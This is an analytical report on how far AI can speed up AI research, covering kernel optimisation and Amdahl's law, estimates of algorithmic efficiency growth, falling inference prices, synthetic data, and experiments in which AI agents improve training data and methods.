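Google's two figures for its matrix multiplication kernel show how much further work on that kernel could save. If a kernel takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, then

fraction of total time saved = p × (1 − 1/s)

With s at 1.23 and a saving of 1%, the kernel's share of Gemini's training time (p) was about 5%. Even a kernel that ran instantly could not have saved more than that. The 1% is rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

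Making the kernel another 23% faster would save less, about 0.8% of training time, because the kernel now takes only about 4.4% of that time.

This effect, also seen in the earlier example of two 50-hour procedures, is called Amdahl's law in computing. *ScaleFold* (2024) found that attention took 34% of each step in training AlphaFold, layer normalisation took 14%, and the routines that update the model took 15%. If engineers made all three twice as fast, the step would take 68.5% of its former time, and the untouched operations would grow from 37% of the step to 54%. If the three parts took no time, training would still be only 2.7 times as fast.

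A chip's calculation speed and the rate at which its memory delivers data also limit how fast a kernel can run, and gains get smaller as code approaches these limits. For example, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports that choosing better block sizes for matrix multiplication cut a kernel's running time on Huawei's Ascend chips by 6.55%.

Engineers can sometimes get more performance by changing what the chip has to do. One method is to combine several operations into one kernel, so that the chip doesn't have to write each intermediate result to memory and read it back. Another is to find a calculation with fewer steps. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply certain four-by-four matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49, the first improvement for that case in 56 years. This is an impressive mathematical result, but it removes only about 2% of the multiplications.

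A 1% saving on OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute would have been worth about $50 million, but a saving of that size is small compared with progress in algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. At that rate, it would take about 110 separate 1% cuts in training time to match one year of algorithmic progress.

The total gain from AI-written infrastructure code could be much larger than the gain in any one of these examples, because companies run thousands of kernels and keep adding new ones. But some of that work only prevents losses. Kernels tuned for an old chip do not use a new one well, so someone has to rewrite them. AI greatly reduces the effort this takes, though the gains do not simply accumulate from one generation of chips to the next.

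### A 52-fold speed-up in a fixed test

Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

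Anthropic warns that the 52-fold gain should not be read as a speed-up of real training, because its size depends heavily on how much room the starting code left for improvement. Code that becomes 52 times as fast must have started at less than 2% of the speed it could reach. If a company's production code already ran at 40% of the chip's limit, no rewrite that did the same calculations could make it more than 2.5 times as fast.

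Production code is also harder to test. Claude can run the code for a small model repeatedly, but a company can't repeat a frontier training run to compare two kernels. A change that slightly reduces numerical accuracy might pass a short test and then spoil a run that lasts for months. Large runs lose time to communication between chips and to broken hardware, problems that hardly arise in a small test.

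The reported gains vary widely with the code that AI started from:

| Code that AI improved | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's small training test | About 52 times |
| Training of a large model at Klarna, a payments company | 2 times |
| Meta's advertising model on NVIDIA chips | Over 1.6 times |
| Meta's advertising model on its own chips | Over 1.25 times |
| Gemini training, from one kernel | 1.01 times |

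These results come from different AI systems, so the table is not a controlled comparison, and nobody measured how well people had tuned each piece of code beforehand. But the pattern fits the idea that AI finds larger savings in code that people have worked on less. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks to reach Klarna's result.

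The Anthropic test is more useful for comparing models with each other than with people. All the models start from the same code, and the speed-up Claude could find grew about 17-fold in less than a year. The human estimate covers at most a day's work, but a person might get well past a fourfold speed-up in a month.

### How much reaches the researcher

A faster kernel is supposed to give the same answer as the old one, and the evaluator rejects it if the answer is wrong. Researchers who use it therefore get the same results sooner or for less money, which is a gain in throughput.

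A partial exception is when a new network design does badly in a trial because nobody has written good kernels for it. If AI can write those kernels in hours, researchers can compare designs more fairly, which gives them better evidence but doesn't improve their judgement.

If a company instead used a 1% saving to train a stronger model, then on the earlier figures the next model would gain less than 0.1 ECI points and add only about 0.6% to research effort. Better judgement would account for just part of that increase.

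Engineers' time may matter more than chip time. Meta says its engineers now spend less time on low-level code and more on designing models and improving training methods. This could lead to better experiments, but Meta does not say how much time has shifted or what the results were.

Cheng and colleagues asked more than 30 systems researchers how they spend their time. Designing and evaluating solutions, the two stages that AI search automates, took about 40% of it. If those stages took no time, a project would finish about 1.7 times as fast. People still have to choose the problem, build the evaluator and write up the results, and the search doesn't change how hard that work is. At Anthropic, human review has similarly become a bottleneck now that Claude writes most of the company's code.

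AI has become better at one kind of research. FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, used millions of samples from a language model to improve programs of up to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples and can improve programs of hundreds of lines. Each sample is a small experiment, so AlphaEvolve learns far more per experiment, which is how this report defines researcher quality. Novikov and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve did better with better language models, whereas FunSearch had not benefited from larger ones.

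Some of the solutions are also inventive. In one of Cheng and colleagues' searches, a language model balanced work across chips using Hamilton's method, a rule from political science for allocating seats in a legislature.

But faster kernels contributed little to this improvement, which came mainly from better language models and a better search method. The improvement is also limited to problems where a person has already decided what to improve and a computer can score each attempt.

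## Measured trends in algorithmic efficiency and the price of inference

A faster kernel does the same calculation in less time. A better network design, training method or dataset can also let a model reach the same ability with less calculation. Such improvements raise algorithmic efficiency, which outside researchers have estimated for language models dating back to 2012. More recently, they have also tracked the price of running trained models.

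### Measuring what compute does not explain

Researchers infer algorithmic efficiency because they cannot observe it directly. They take a gain in AI capability and attribute to algorithms the part that extra training compute doesn't explain, just as economists attribute to technology the part of output growth that extra workers and machines don't explain. In the simplest version, which Cunningham and colleagues set out, capability C is algorithmic efficiency A multiplied by training compute T, so A is C divided by T.

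The figures used earlier to calculate loop strength show how much this depends on knowing T. The best ECI scores rise by about 15 points a year, and each doubling of training compute goes with a gain of about 4.5 points. Efficiency has to account for the part of the yearly rise that growth in compute doesn't explain.

| Growth in training compute over a year | ECI points that compute explains | ECI points left over | Implied gain in efficiency |
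|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15 | 10 times |
| 2 times | 4.5 | 10.5 | 5 times |
| 4.5 times | 9.8 | 5.2 | 2.2 times |

The same progress in capability can therefore mean that efficiency doubled or that it rose tenfold. Public data on training compute have been scarce since 2024, so outsiders often can't tell which row is closest to the truth.

Researchers measure gains in algorithmic efficiency in two main ways. Some choose a level of ability, list the AI models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and calculate how fast the required compute fell. Others use data from many AI models to fit a statistical relationship between compute, ability and time.

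### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

In Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the training compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, which means efficiency roughly tripled each year and grew about 22,000-fold over the whole period. They concluded that growth in compute had contributed more to the models' improvement than better algorithms had. Their estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

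*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and other colleagues, combines many benchmarks into one capability score, the approach behind the ECI. Its main estimate is that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. A direct search for models that matched earlier ones with less compute gave about tenfold, and a simpler statistical method gave twentyfold.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho reviews these estimates and gives a personal best guess of tenfold a year, counting all stages of training. He puts an 80% chance on a figure between 2 and 50. A tenfold rate would have put the feedback loop over the threshold in the earlier calculation, but Ho acknowledges that his guess could easily change.

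The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher measured how fast the required compute fell at each of several levels of ability. The weighted average was about 60-fold a year, so the requirement halved about every two months. The median was 16-fold, and Scher said in a forum discussion that he prefers it because a few extreme cases affect it less.

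Catch-up progress is the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing ability falls. Later developers know that the goal is possible, and they can copy published methods or train on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Distillation makes it easier to reach an existing level of ability, but Ho points out that it does not let a company reach higher abilities with its largest training budget. Even if the compute needed for last year's abilities falls 60-fold a year, the newest models need not improve nearly that fast. For AI research, catch-up progress makes AI workers as capable as last year's cheaper, but does little to produce more capable ones.

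| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training compute needed to predict text equally well, 2012 to 2023 | 3 times (95% range 1.5 to 64) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute needed for an equal score across many benchmarks | 6 times (2 to 50 across families of models) |
| Ho | Personal judgement covering all stages of training | 10 times (80% range 2 to 50) |
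| MIRI | Training compute needed to match an ability that already exists | 16 times (median) or 60 times (weighted average) |

The ranges are wide partly because a few models can change the result. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency kept improving at that rate for a year, it would rise more than 200-million-fold.

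Statistical models avoid such absurd results but need stronger assumptions. Ho acknowledges that his 2024 study assumed all companies had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

Ho also compares two OpenAI models trained with about the same compute, GPT-3 and the much later gpt-oss-20b. The later model does far better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies that efficiency rose two- to fivefold a year. Because the two models used similar compute, this estimate depends less on assumptions about the effect of scaling. It supports the view that efficiency rises several-fold a year, although part of that gain may come from better data, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025).

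### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which discoveries produced the efficiency gain, something an estimate from past models can't show. They trained small models with and without particular innovations and measured how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well.

Most of the changes Gundlach and colleagues tested saved less than half of the compute. Together, the changes made training 7.9 times as efficient, not the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate gains. Improvements evidently overlap, so a company using two methods that each double efficiency may get less than a fourfold gain. After adding published estimates for innovations they could not test, such as better data, they reached a total of about 76-fold at small scale, far below 22,000-fold.

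The rest of the gain seems to depend on the size of the training run. Before the Transformer, many language models used a design called an LSTM. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a modest level of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level, which required a larger run.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the training budgets of 2023. They estimate that the move from LSTMs to early Transformers made training 352 times as efficient at that scale. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributed another 3.7-fold, and everything else about 2.6-fold. Together, these gains multiply to roughly 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Measured in doublings, the first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88% of the total.

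If this is right, much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms came from two discoveries and the use of many more chips. Suppose a company trains a larger model every year and changes nothing else. Its models' efficiency relative to LSTMs will still rise each year, by 63% in one example that Gundlach and colleagues calculate. Relative to an ordinary Transformer, the annual gain is zero, because the same models are always twice as efficient.

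People inside AI companies describe a steadier flow of new ideas. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, as saying that every frontier company regularly finds improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold, and occasionally tenfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes his guess that the combined gain was about fourfold a year in 2025. A fourfold gain would take about eight 1.2-fold improvements if their effects multiplied, and more if they overlapped, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

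The experiments had serious limits. The largest model had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and the results for 2023 are extrapolated from the measured trends over several orders of magnitude. The work also stops in 2023 and omits later training stages. But the conclusion that the two changes account for most of the gain would still hold if the measured trends were moderately wrong. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a separate analysis by Gundlach, estimates progress at about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size are held fixed, which is close to the small-scale results.

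### If training compute stopped growing

Scale dependence matters for the feedback loop because a company that automates its research may have better algorithms long before it has more chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with a simple model:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here capability is training compute (T) multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithmic efficiency (A). If T is 10 and A is 5, capability is 50. If researchers double A to 10, capability doubles to 100. If they double A again to 20, capability stays at 100, because T is now the smaller number. Further discoveries don't help until the company gets more compute. If it doubles T to 20, capability rises to 400.

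In this model, better algorithms would stop improving AI researchers soon after training compute stopped growing. The company could still add more AI researchers by making inference cheaper.

Cunningham and colleagues reply that companies may have found algorithms suited to large runs because their compute was growing, and would look for methods suited to small runs if that growth stopped.

University researchers have been short of compute all along, so they already had a reason to look for those methods. The gain at small scale was still only about 1.5-fold a year, which suggests that the methods are hard to find, although universities had far less money for the search than companies did. Ho suspects so too, but he doesn't rule out that a large and very capable AI workforce would find them.

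It may also be hard to recognise a good method without a large run. As Gundlach and colleagues point out, an algorithm could do worse than the standard one in small tests but better in large ones. A company with fixed compute might discard it.

The extreme model already fits recent progress poorly. According to Ho, capabilities improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and he thinks the reason is probably better data. If companies can keep improving their data without using more compute, AI researchers could keep getting better too.

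Ho's two corrections affect the loop calculation in opposite directions. A tenfold yearly gain in efficiency would make research look much more productive than a threefold gain does. But if growing training compute caused much of the gain, research contributed less to it, and more research on the same chips would achieve less than past trends suggest. On balance, Ho thinks self-sustaining acceleration from software alone is less likely than he did before looking into the question.

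### Why inference gets cheaper

Epoch AI finds that the price of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Several technical changes have contributed to this decline.

A company can use distillation to make a smaller model that copies a larger one, called the teacher. Ho gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters. Training DistilBERT took about 3% of the compute used to train BERT, but this excludes the compute for BERT itself, which had to be trained first.

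Lowering a model's precision means storing each of its numbers in fewer bits. Using 8 bits instead of 16 halves the data a chip has to fetch from memory for each word it generates. The rounding can make answers worse, so engineers have to check how much they can lower the precision.

Sparse models use only part of the network for each word. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small routing network sends each word to a few of many specialised parts. A model with 100 billion parameters might use only 10 billion for each word, so it does about a tenth of the calculation it would do if it used them all. Its chips still have to hold all 100 billion in memory.

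Better serving software makes fuller use of each chip. For example, it can answer many requests together, so that the chip fetches the model's parameters once for the whole group.

Companies can also spend more on training to make inference cheaper. A small model trained on far more data can match a larger model that would be cheaper to train, and it costs less each time it runs. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times as much training compute can cut inference compute about tenfold. This is worthwhile for a model that serves millions of users or runs as thousands of AI workers, but it shifts part of the cost from inference to training.

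Prices also fall because chips improve and companies compete. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tried to remove both effects in their 2025 study "The Price of Progress". They used open models, which anyone can download and serve, and divided the fall in price by the improvement in hardware. According to Tadepalli, hardware contributed about 1.3-fold a year and algorithms about threefold. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the algorithmic gain was 3.2-fold, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 6.8. The data cover only April 2024 to November 2025.

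The threefold figure happens to match the older estimate for pre-training, but it measures the fall in the cost of using a model with a given ability, while the older estimate measures the fall in the cost of producing one. These costs can move in opposite directions, as when a company spends more on training to make a small model good enough to replace a larger one that costs more to run.

The price of a token can also be a poor guide to the price of finished work. Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 2,000 tokens on a task, so each attempt costs 2 cents. A newer model costs $2 per million tokens, but its reasoning takes 20,000 tokens, so each attempt costs 4 cents. The price per attempt has doubled even though the price per token has fallen fivefold. But if the old model succeeds one time in ten and the new one nine times in ten, the price per completed task has fallen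 from 20 cents to about 4.4 cents.

A company that uses its own models for research should care about the last of these prices, and about its own costs more than the market price. Its costs and the market price can differ a good deal when chips are scarce. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in May 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If so, every chip that runs an AI researcher could have served a paying customer instead, even if the model has become more efficient.

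### More workers

When inference takes less compute, a company can run more AI workers on the same chips. Forethought expects that soon after AI can do all AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers today.

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, compares this to population growth. In his model, research speeds up by itself only if the AI population grows fast enough and AI takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough. If only the population grows, the tasks that only people can do limit the pace of research. If AI only learns to do more tasks, the same number of AI workers must cover more of them.

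He measures population growth by an "efficiency return", which is Forethought's r applied to the efficiency of inference, with the same threshold of 1. His central estimate of 1.07 combines four measurements. The table shows the estimate each would give alone, with research staff growing about 2.4-fold a year.

| Measurement | Gain per year | Efficiency return |
|---|---|---|
| Inference on science questions, after allowing for hardware | 3.2 times | 1.36 |
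| Pre-training of language models | 2.7 times | 1.15 |
| Training of image-recognition models | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
| Language-model gains that do not depend on scale | 1.1 times | 0.10 |

Tadepalli gives half the weight to the first row because inference efficiency determines the number of AI workers. The corresponding return for AI's share of research tasks is 3.45, so he expects the AI population to be the tighter limit. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations, but he warns that this is not the probability of an acceleration. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all of his other inputs would.

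The model leaves out experiment compute, so it can't show whether a growing AI workforce would have enough chips to test its ideas. It also counts better performance on the same task as a gain in efficiency. Tadepalli accepts that this rules out an acceleration driven by better-than-human research taste.

Large numbers of workers also have to divide a problem and combine their results. Phil Trammell argues in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* (July 2026) that this need could limit progress even with millions of AI researchers. Some work, such as testing 1,000 versions of a kernel, is easy to divide, but a chain of experiments in which each result determines the next is much harder.

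### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A company can instead spend the saving on having each AI worker reason for longer. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gained as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from about ten times the training compute. These benchmarks have definite right answers, and the gain may be smaller for decisions such as which line of research to fund.

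The benefit of repeated attempts depends on being able to check the answers. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance of including at least one correct solution. A test that identifies correct solutions can therefore make an unreliable model fairly reliable. If nobody can tell which answer is right, choosing one of the 20 at random still succeeds only one time in ten.

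A kernel is cheap to check, but an idea for a new network design may need an expensive training run. Suppose a model uses $100 of inference to develop an idea that takes $10,000 of compute to test. A tenfold fall in the price of inference would save $90 out of $10,100, or less than 1%.

Cheaper inference can therefore raise researcher quality on problems where ideas can be tested easily and reliably. On other problems, extra attempts mostly add to the ideas waiting to be tested, unless the model can use the additional reasoning to predict which ones will work.

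### How companies divide their compute

OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research compute for experiments, according to the estimate given earlier, and the Chinese company MiniMax seems to have divided its compute similarly. Epoch AI estimates that final runs took about 12% of MiniMax's research compute, with a 90% range of 6 to 24%, excluding its video models. These are outside estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) now covers five of the largest developers.

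The figures for 2024 predate the heavy use of AI coding agents inside these companies. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had risen 100-fold in six months, but it did not give the share itself. Because a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at no more than 1%. A starting share of 0.05% would have risen to 5%, and one of 0.2% would have risen to 20%.

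That growth amounts to doubling about every 27 days, so it can't last long. At that rate, even a 5% share of the company's research compute would grow to 100% in about four months.

The amount of AI work probably grew by more than the share did. If OpenAI's total research compute also rose, or its models came to use less compute per token, the company got more than 100 times as many tokens. However, Naam's figures for OpenAI suggest that tokens are a poor measure of research.

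A company with a fixed supply of chips has to take compute for AI workers from other uses. If the AI workers' share of compute rose to 20% and the increase came entirely from experiments, the share for experiments would fall from 90% to about 70%. To justify the change, the AI workers would have to make the remaining experiments considerably more useful.

So far, growth in computing capacity has made that choice less pressing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (November 2026), Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Capacity for running AI agents is also growing faster than raw computing power, 4.6-fold over a year compared with 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's measure of this capacity accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as calculation speed. Companies can therefore add AI workers and experiments at the same time,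 which makes it harder to tell from their budgets which of the two they value more.

### Separating AI's contribution from people's

Time series of algorithmic efficiency combine any gains from human researchers, AI workers, more experiments and larger training runs. Suppose efficiency triples two years in a row, but AI writes most of the code only in the second year. AI may have added nothing, or it may have compensated for improvements becoming harder to find, as better design software did for chip engineers.

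The estimates for 2012 to 2023 are a useful record of progress before language models did much research. They show a threefold yearly gain, while Ho's guess for today is tenfold. Part of the difference comes from Ho's wider definition, which counts later stages of training that the older estimate left out, so AI can't be credited with all of it. Ho thinks progress may have sped up in recent years but is unsure how fast it was before.

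Falling inference prices also don't show whether AI contributed to the decline, because customers would see the same price whether a model or an engineer wrote the faster serving software.

To measure AI's contribution, a company would need records of who proposed, built and tested each improvement it adopted. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produced. Even that share would be an imperfect measure, because people might have found many of the same improvements a few weeks later.

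## Experiments in which AI agents improve training data and training methods

Experiments can show how much of the progress in efficiency came from AI, which efficiency trends can't. Researchers give AI agents (models that run code and use other tools over many steps) a training problem and a fixed budget, then compare the agents' training method with the one people had been using. In nearly all of the published experiments, the agents improved a small test model that was not used to do research.

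### How models produce training data

Pre-training needs a huge amount of text, which models can filter. A company might have a large model grade a sample of web pages for usefulness, train a small, fast classifier to predict the grades, and run it over billions of pages. A model can also rewrite pages, for example by removing menus and broken formatting while keeping the facts.

In post-training, which turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or agent, a strong model can distil its abilities into a weaker one by writing worked examples for it to copy. A model can also learn from its own answers if they are graded. For example, if it writes ten answers to each question and a grader picks the best, training on those picks makes its typical answer more like its best one.

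Models can also write tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Each task needs an automatic way to check whether an attempt succeeded. For instance, a model can make a programming task by putting a bug into a working program and using the program's existing tests to check any repair.

If a model attempts such a task eight times and passes twice, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, its average score is 0.25. A method called GRPO compares each attempt with this average, so the two passes count as 0.75 above average and the six failures as 0.25 below. If all eight pass or all eight fail, no attempt differs from the average and the model learns nothing. A company therefore needs tasks that its current model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as the model improves. Because the check determines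 which attempts were right, the model can become better than whoever wrote the tasks.

Researchers developed these methods in 2022 and 2023. In STaR (2022), a model wrote out its reasoning on problems with known answers and trained mainly on the attempts that reached the correct answer. Self-Instruct, from the same year, started with 175 tasks written by people and used GPT-3 to generate about 52,000 more. In 2023, Stanford researchers used a similar method to train Alpaca, a small instruction-following model, on examples that cost less than $500 to generate. Microsoft's phi-1 learned to program partly from textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5.

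### Training on the output of earlier models

If models learn from text that other models wrote, errors could build up from one generation to the next. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training a series of small language models, each on text from its predecessor. The models got steadily worse at predicting real text, an effect known as model collapse.

To see why, suppose you estimate the variance in people's heights from a random sample of 100, generate 100 new heights from the estimate, and repeat the process. Small samples tend to miss extreme values, so with the usual formula the estimated variance shrinks by 1% per generation on average. After 100 generations, about 37% of it is left. In language, the extreme values correspond to rare facts and unusual turns of phrase.

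This happens because each generation's data replaces the previous generation's. Companies can instead keep the original text and add to it. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the human data in every generation, the models degraded far less. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, showed mathematically that in a simple linear model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replaces old data, but never rises above about 1.6 times its initial level if the data accumulates.

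Selecting training data also helps, provided that the selection adds information the model lacks. A program that passes reliable tests is good training data whether a person or a model wrote it. Having a model grade its own essays is a weaker check, because it may score its own mistakes as correct.

Some methods can help without a stronger teacher. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, reports that a model can improve its pre-training by generating extra text from a fixed amount of human data. In a related method, a model turns a small collection of specialised text into a larger and more varied one, and learns the subject better from that than from the original. The human text limits which facts such a model can learn, but a model evidently doesn't learn everything in a text by training on it once.

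### Is most algorithmic progress really data progress?

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge argues that better data, rather than better algorithms, accounts for most of the AI progress that compute doesn't explain. Epoch AI also says "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer, because the term covers better data. If Millidge is right, the ability of agents to improve data matters a great deal.

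Millidge's main example compares two open models, Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 and Alibaba's Qwen3 from 2025. He says their architecture and training set-up are practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs vastly better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to data that is more plentiful and much closer to the tasks people test. He also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-made data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly, as far as he can tell, from large AI developers.

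He admits that he offers no detailed evidence, and suggests training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, reports a small version of this experiment. It combined public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025 and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data alone made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes alone 3.7 times.

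When both changed together, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying these figures would give. The gains overlap, so data's share of the total depends on which change is counted first. Measured in doublings, data accounts for about nine tenths of the total if it is counted first and about half if the recipes are. Either way, the result favours Millidge, though less decisively than the figure of 12 suggests.

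The experiment may exaggerate the importance of data for frontier models. Its largest runs used about 30,000 times less compute than GPT-3 did in 2020. Small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, but a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality than with a small, clean collection repeated dozens of times. New recipes also made very large runs possible by keeping training stable and fitting the work onto thousands of chips, a benefit that a comparison of small runs doesn't measure.

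The experiment also left out synthetic text, expert-written examples and tasks for reinforcement learning, the kinds of data that Millidge emphasises most. Gundlach and colleagues found that small-scale innovations explain little of past progress, but this does not establish that data explains the rest, and Fogelson, a co-author, has denied that they claim it must. They measured how well models predict text, which may be a poor guide to how well models do useful work.

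Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI-Bench*, accept that data matters but expect its benefits to run out, because the supply of human text is finite and synthetic text largely repeats what a model has already learned. They argue that a better learning algorithm, however, helps every later training run. Their argument about data is weaker for tasks with automatic checks, where a model can learn things that its predecessor hadn't learned.

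The harder problem for the feedback loop is that more data like Qwen3's might raise benchmark scores without making a model a better researcher. By Millidge's own account, Qwen3 improved so much because its data targeted the abilities that benchmarks measure. On the other hand, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that many past improvements in data look like ones automated researchers could find by trial and error, filtering the text differently, training a model, and checking whether it does better.

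### Agents that change data, architectures and learning algorithms

Xu, Mi and colleagues (*ASI-Evolve*, 2026) applied one agent system to data, network designs and learning algorithms. Si, Yang and colleagues (*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, 2026) had language models propose ideas, turn them into code and learn from the results. Chi and colleagues asked agents to improve the training algorithm in each of ten existing research projects. Shi, He and colleagues (*A-Evolve-Training*, 2026) had agents run the post-training of a larger model at Amazon for several weeks.

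| Experiment | Model trained (parameters) | Search budget | Baseline | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, data | 3 billion | Repeated tests on 500 documents | 40.2, average of 18 benchmarks | 44.1 |
| Xu and colleagues, network design | 1.3 billion | 1,773 rounds | 51.0% average accuracy | 52.0% |
| Xu and colleagues, learning algorithm | 14 billion | 300 rounds | 20.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest | 31.7% |
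| Si and colleagues, post-training | 1.5 billion | 10 rounds of 50 ideas | 48.0% on mathematics problems | 69.4% |
| Si and colleagues, pre-training | 124 million | 10 rounds of 80 ideas | 35.9 minutes to reach a target | 19.7 minutes |
| Chi and colleagues | Up to about 7 billion | 4 hours on one chip per task | 0.10 | 0.25, average of the best system |
| Shi and colleagues | 30 billion | 4 rounds of 8 workers | 0.80 in a reasoning contest | 0.86 |

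In the data experiment, Xu and colleagues' system wrote rules for cleaning each category of text, such as medicine or mathematics. It tried the rules on 500 documents, had a language model grade 50 of the results, and revised the rules. The researchers trained models on the cleaned text only after the system had revised the rules.

Nearly 90% of the total gain came from four of the 18 benchmarks. All four are multiple-choice tests on which the model trained on uncleaned text had scored little better than guessing. The cleaner text may have taught the new model more facts, or it may have helped a small model learn how to answer multiple-choice questions. On the other 14 benchmarks, scores rose by about 0.6 points on average, but they fell on six of them.

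The search for network designs started from DeltaNet, an alternative to the standard Transformer that needs less computation. The system tested its ideas on models with 20 million parameters and then on larger ones, where 105 designs beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues trained five of these at full size. The best scored one percentage point higher than DeltaNet, nearly three times the gain of Mamba2, a strong human design. But an established human refinement of DeltaNet scored below the original in the same test, so differences of this size may partly reflect chance or the choice of benchmarks.

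About half of the 105 designs drew on a library of ideas from 100 human papers, and most of the rest drew on the system's own earlier trials. Xu and colleagues classed only 6.6% as novel. That is still useful research, since people also build mostly on existing ideas, but the library gave the system many ideas to start from.

The baseline learning algorithm was GRPO, which compares each answer with the average of its group. One of the new algorithms instead compares each answer with every other answer in the group. For answers that are either right or wrong, the two comparisons differ only in scale, so any benefit there would have to come from the algorithm's other changes. One of these was to ignore the words with the most influence on each update, which keeps them from dominating training. The seemingly large gain on AIME amounts to three or four more correct answers, since the contest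 has only 30 questions.

Si and colleagues' agents also beat GRPO by removing its limit on the size of updates and its correction for answers written by an earlier version of the model, and by tuning the settings carefully. Their result was slightly better than the best student result from a Stanford course, which was 68.8% on the same problem. On pre-training, the agents did much worse than human experts. They made training 1.8 times as fast, while the experts had made it 17 times as fast, reaching the target in 2.1 minutes. Measured in doublings, the agents' speedup was about a fifth of the experts'.

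The difference probably reflects how much work people had already done on each task. The students had a course assignment, whereas the pre-training task is a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, that skilled engineers have worked on for years. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSOTA*, report a similar success where there was less competition. Their agents beat the published results of 105 AI papers by nearly 10% on average, after about five hours on each. Many of those methods had probably received little further tuning since publication.

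### What agents choose to change

Chi and colleagues' test is the most carefully controlled of these. An agent has four hours to edit a project's code and can use a quick approximate test as often as it likes. The code then runs from scratch for up to 12 hours, and the agent never sees the final test. The original code runs under the same conditions. A score of 0.1 means the agent's version matched the original, and 1.0 is a perfect result, such as answering every question correctly.

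Across 290 attempts the average score was 0.166, and 124 attempts made the algorithm worse or produced no usable result. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's coding tool, averaged 0.250. These scores are better than they sound, because nobody expects a small model to be perfect. There was no human comparison, so it is unclear whether a good engineer would have scored closer to 0.2 or 0.6 in the same four hours.

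Of the 263 attempts in which the agents changed anything, 141 altered only things like training length, model size or numerical settings. The other 122 changed how the model learned, and they scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the rest. More reasoning effort raised the share of these deeper attempts from 8% to 64%. These results suggest that choosing what to work on, which is a matter of research taste, was a large part of the difficulty. They don't prove that deeper changes cause better results, since stronger systems may just be more willing to try them.

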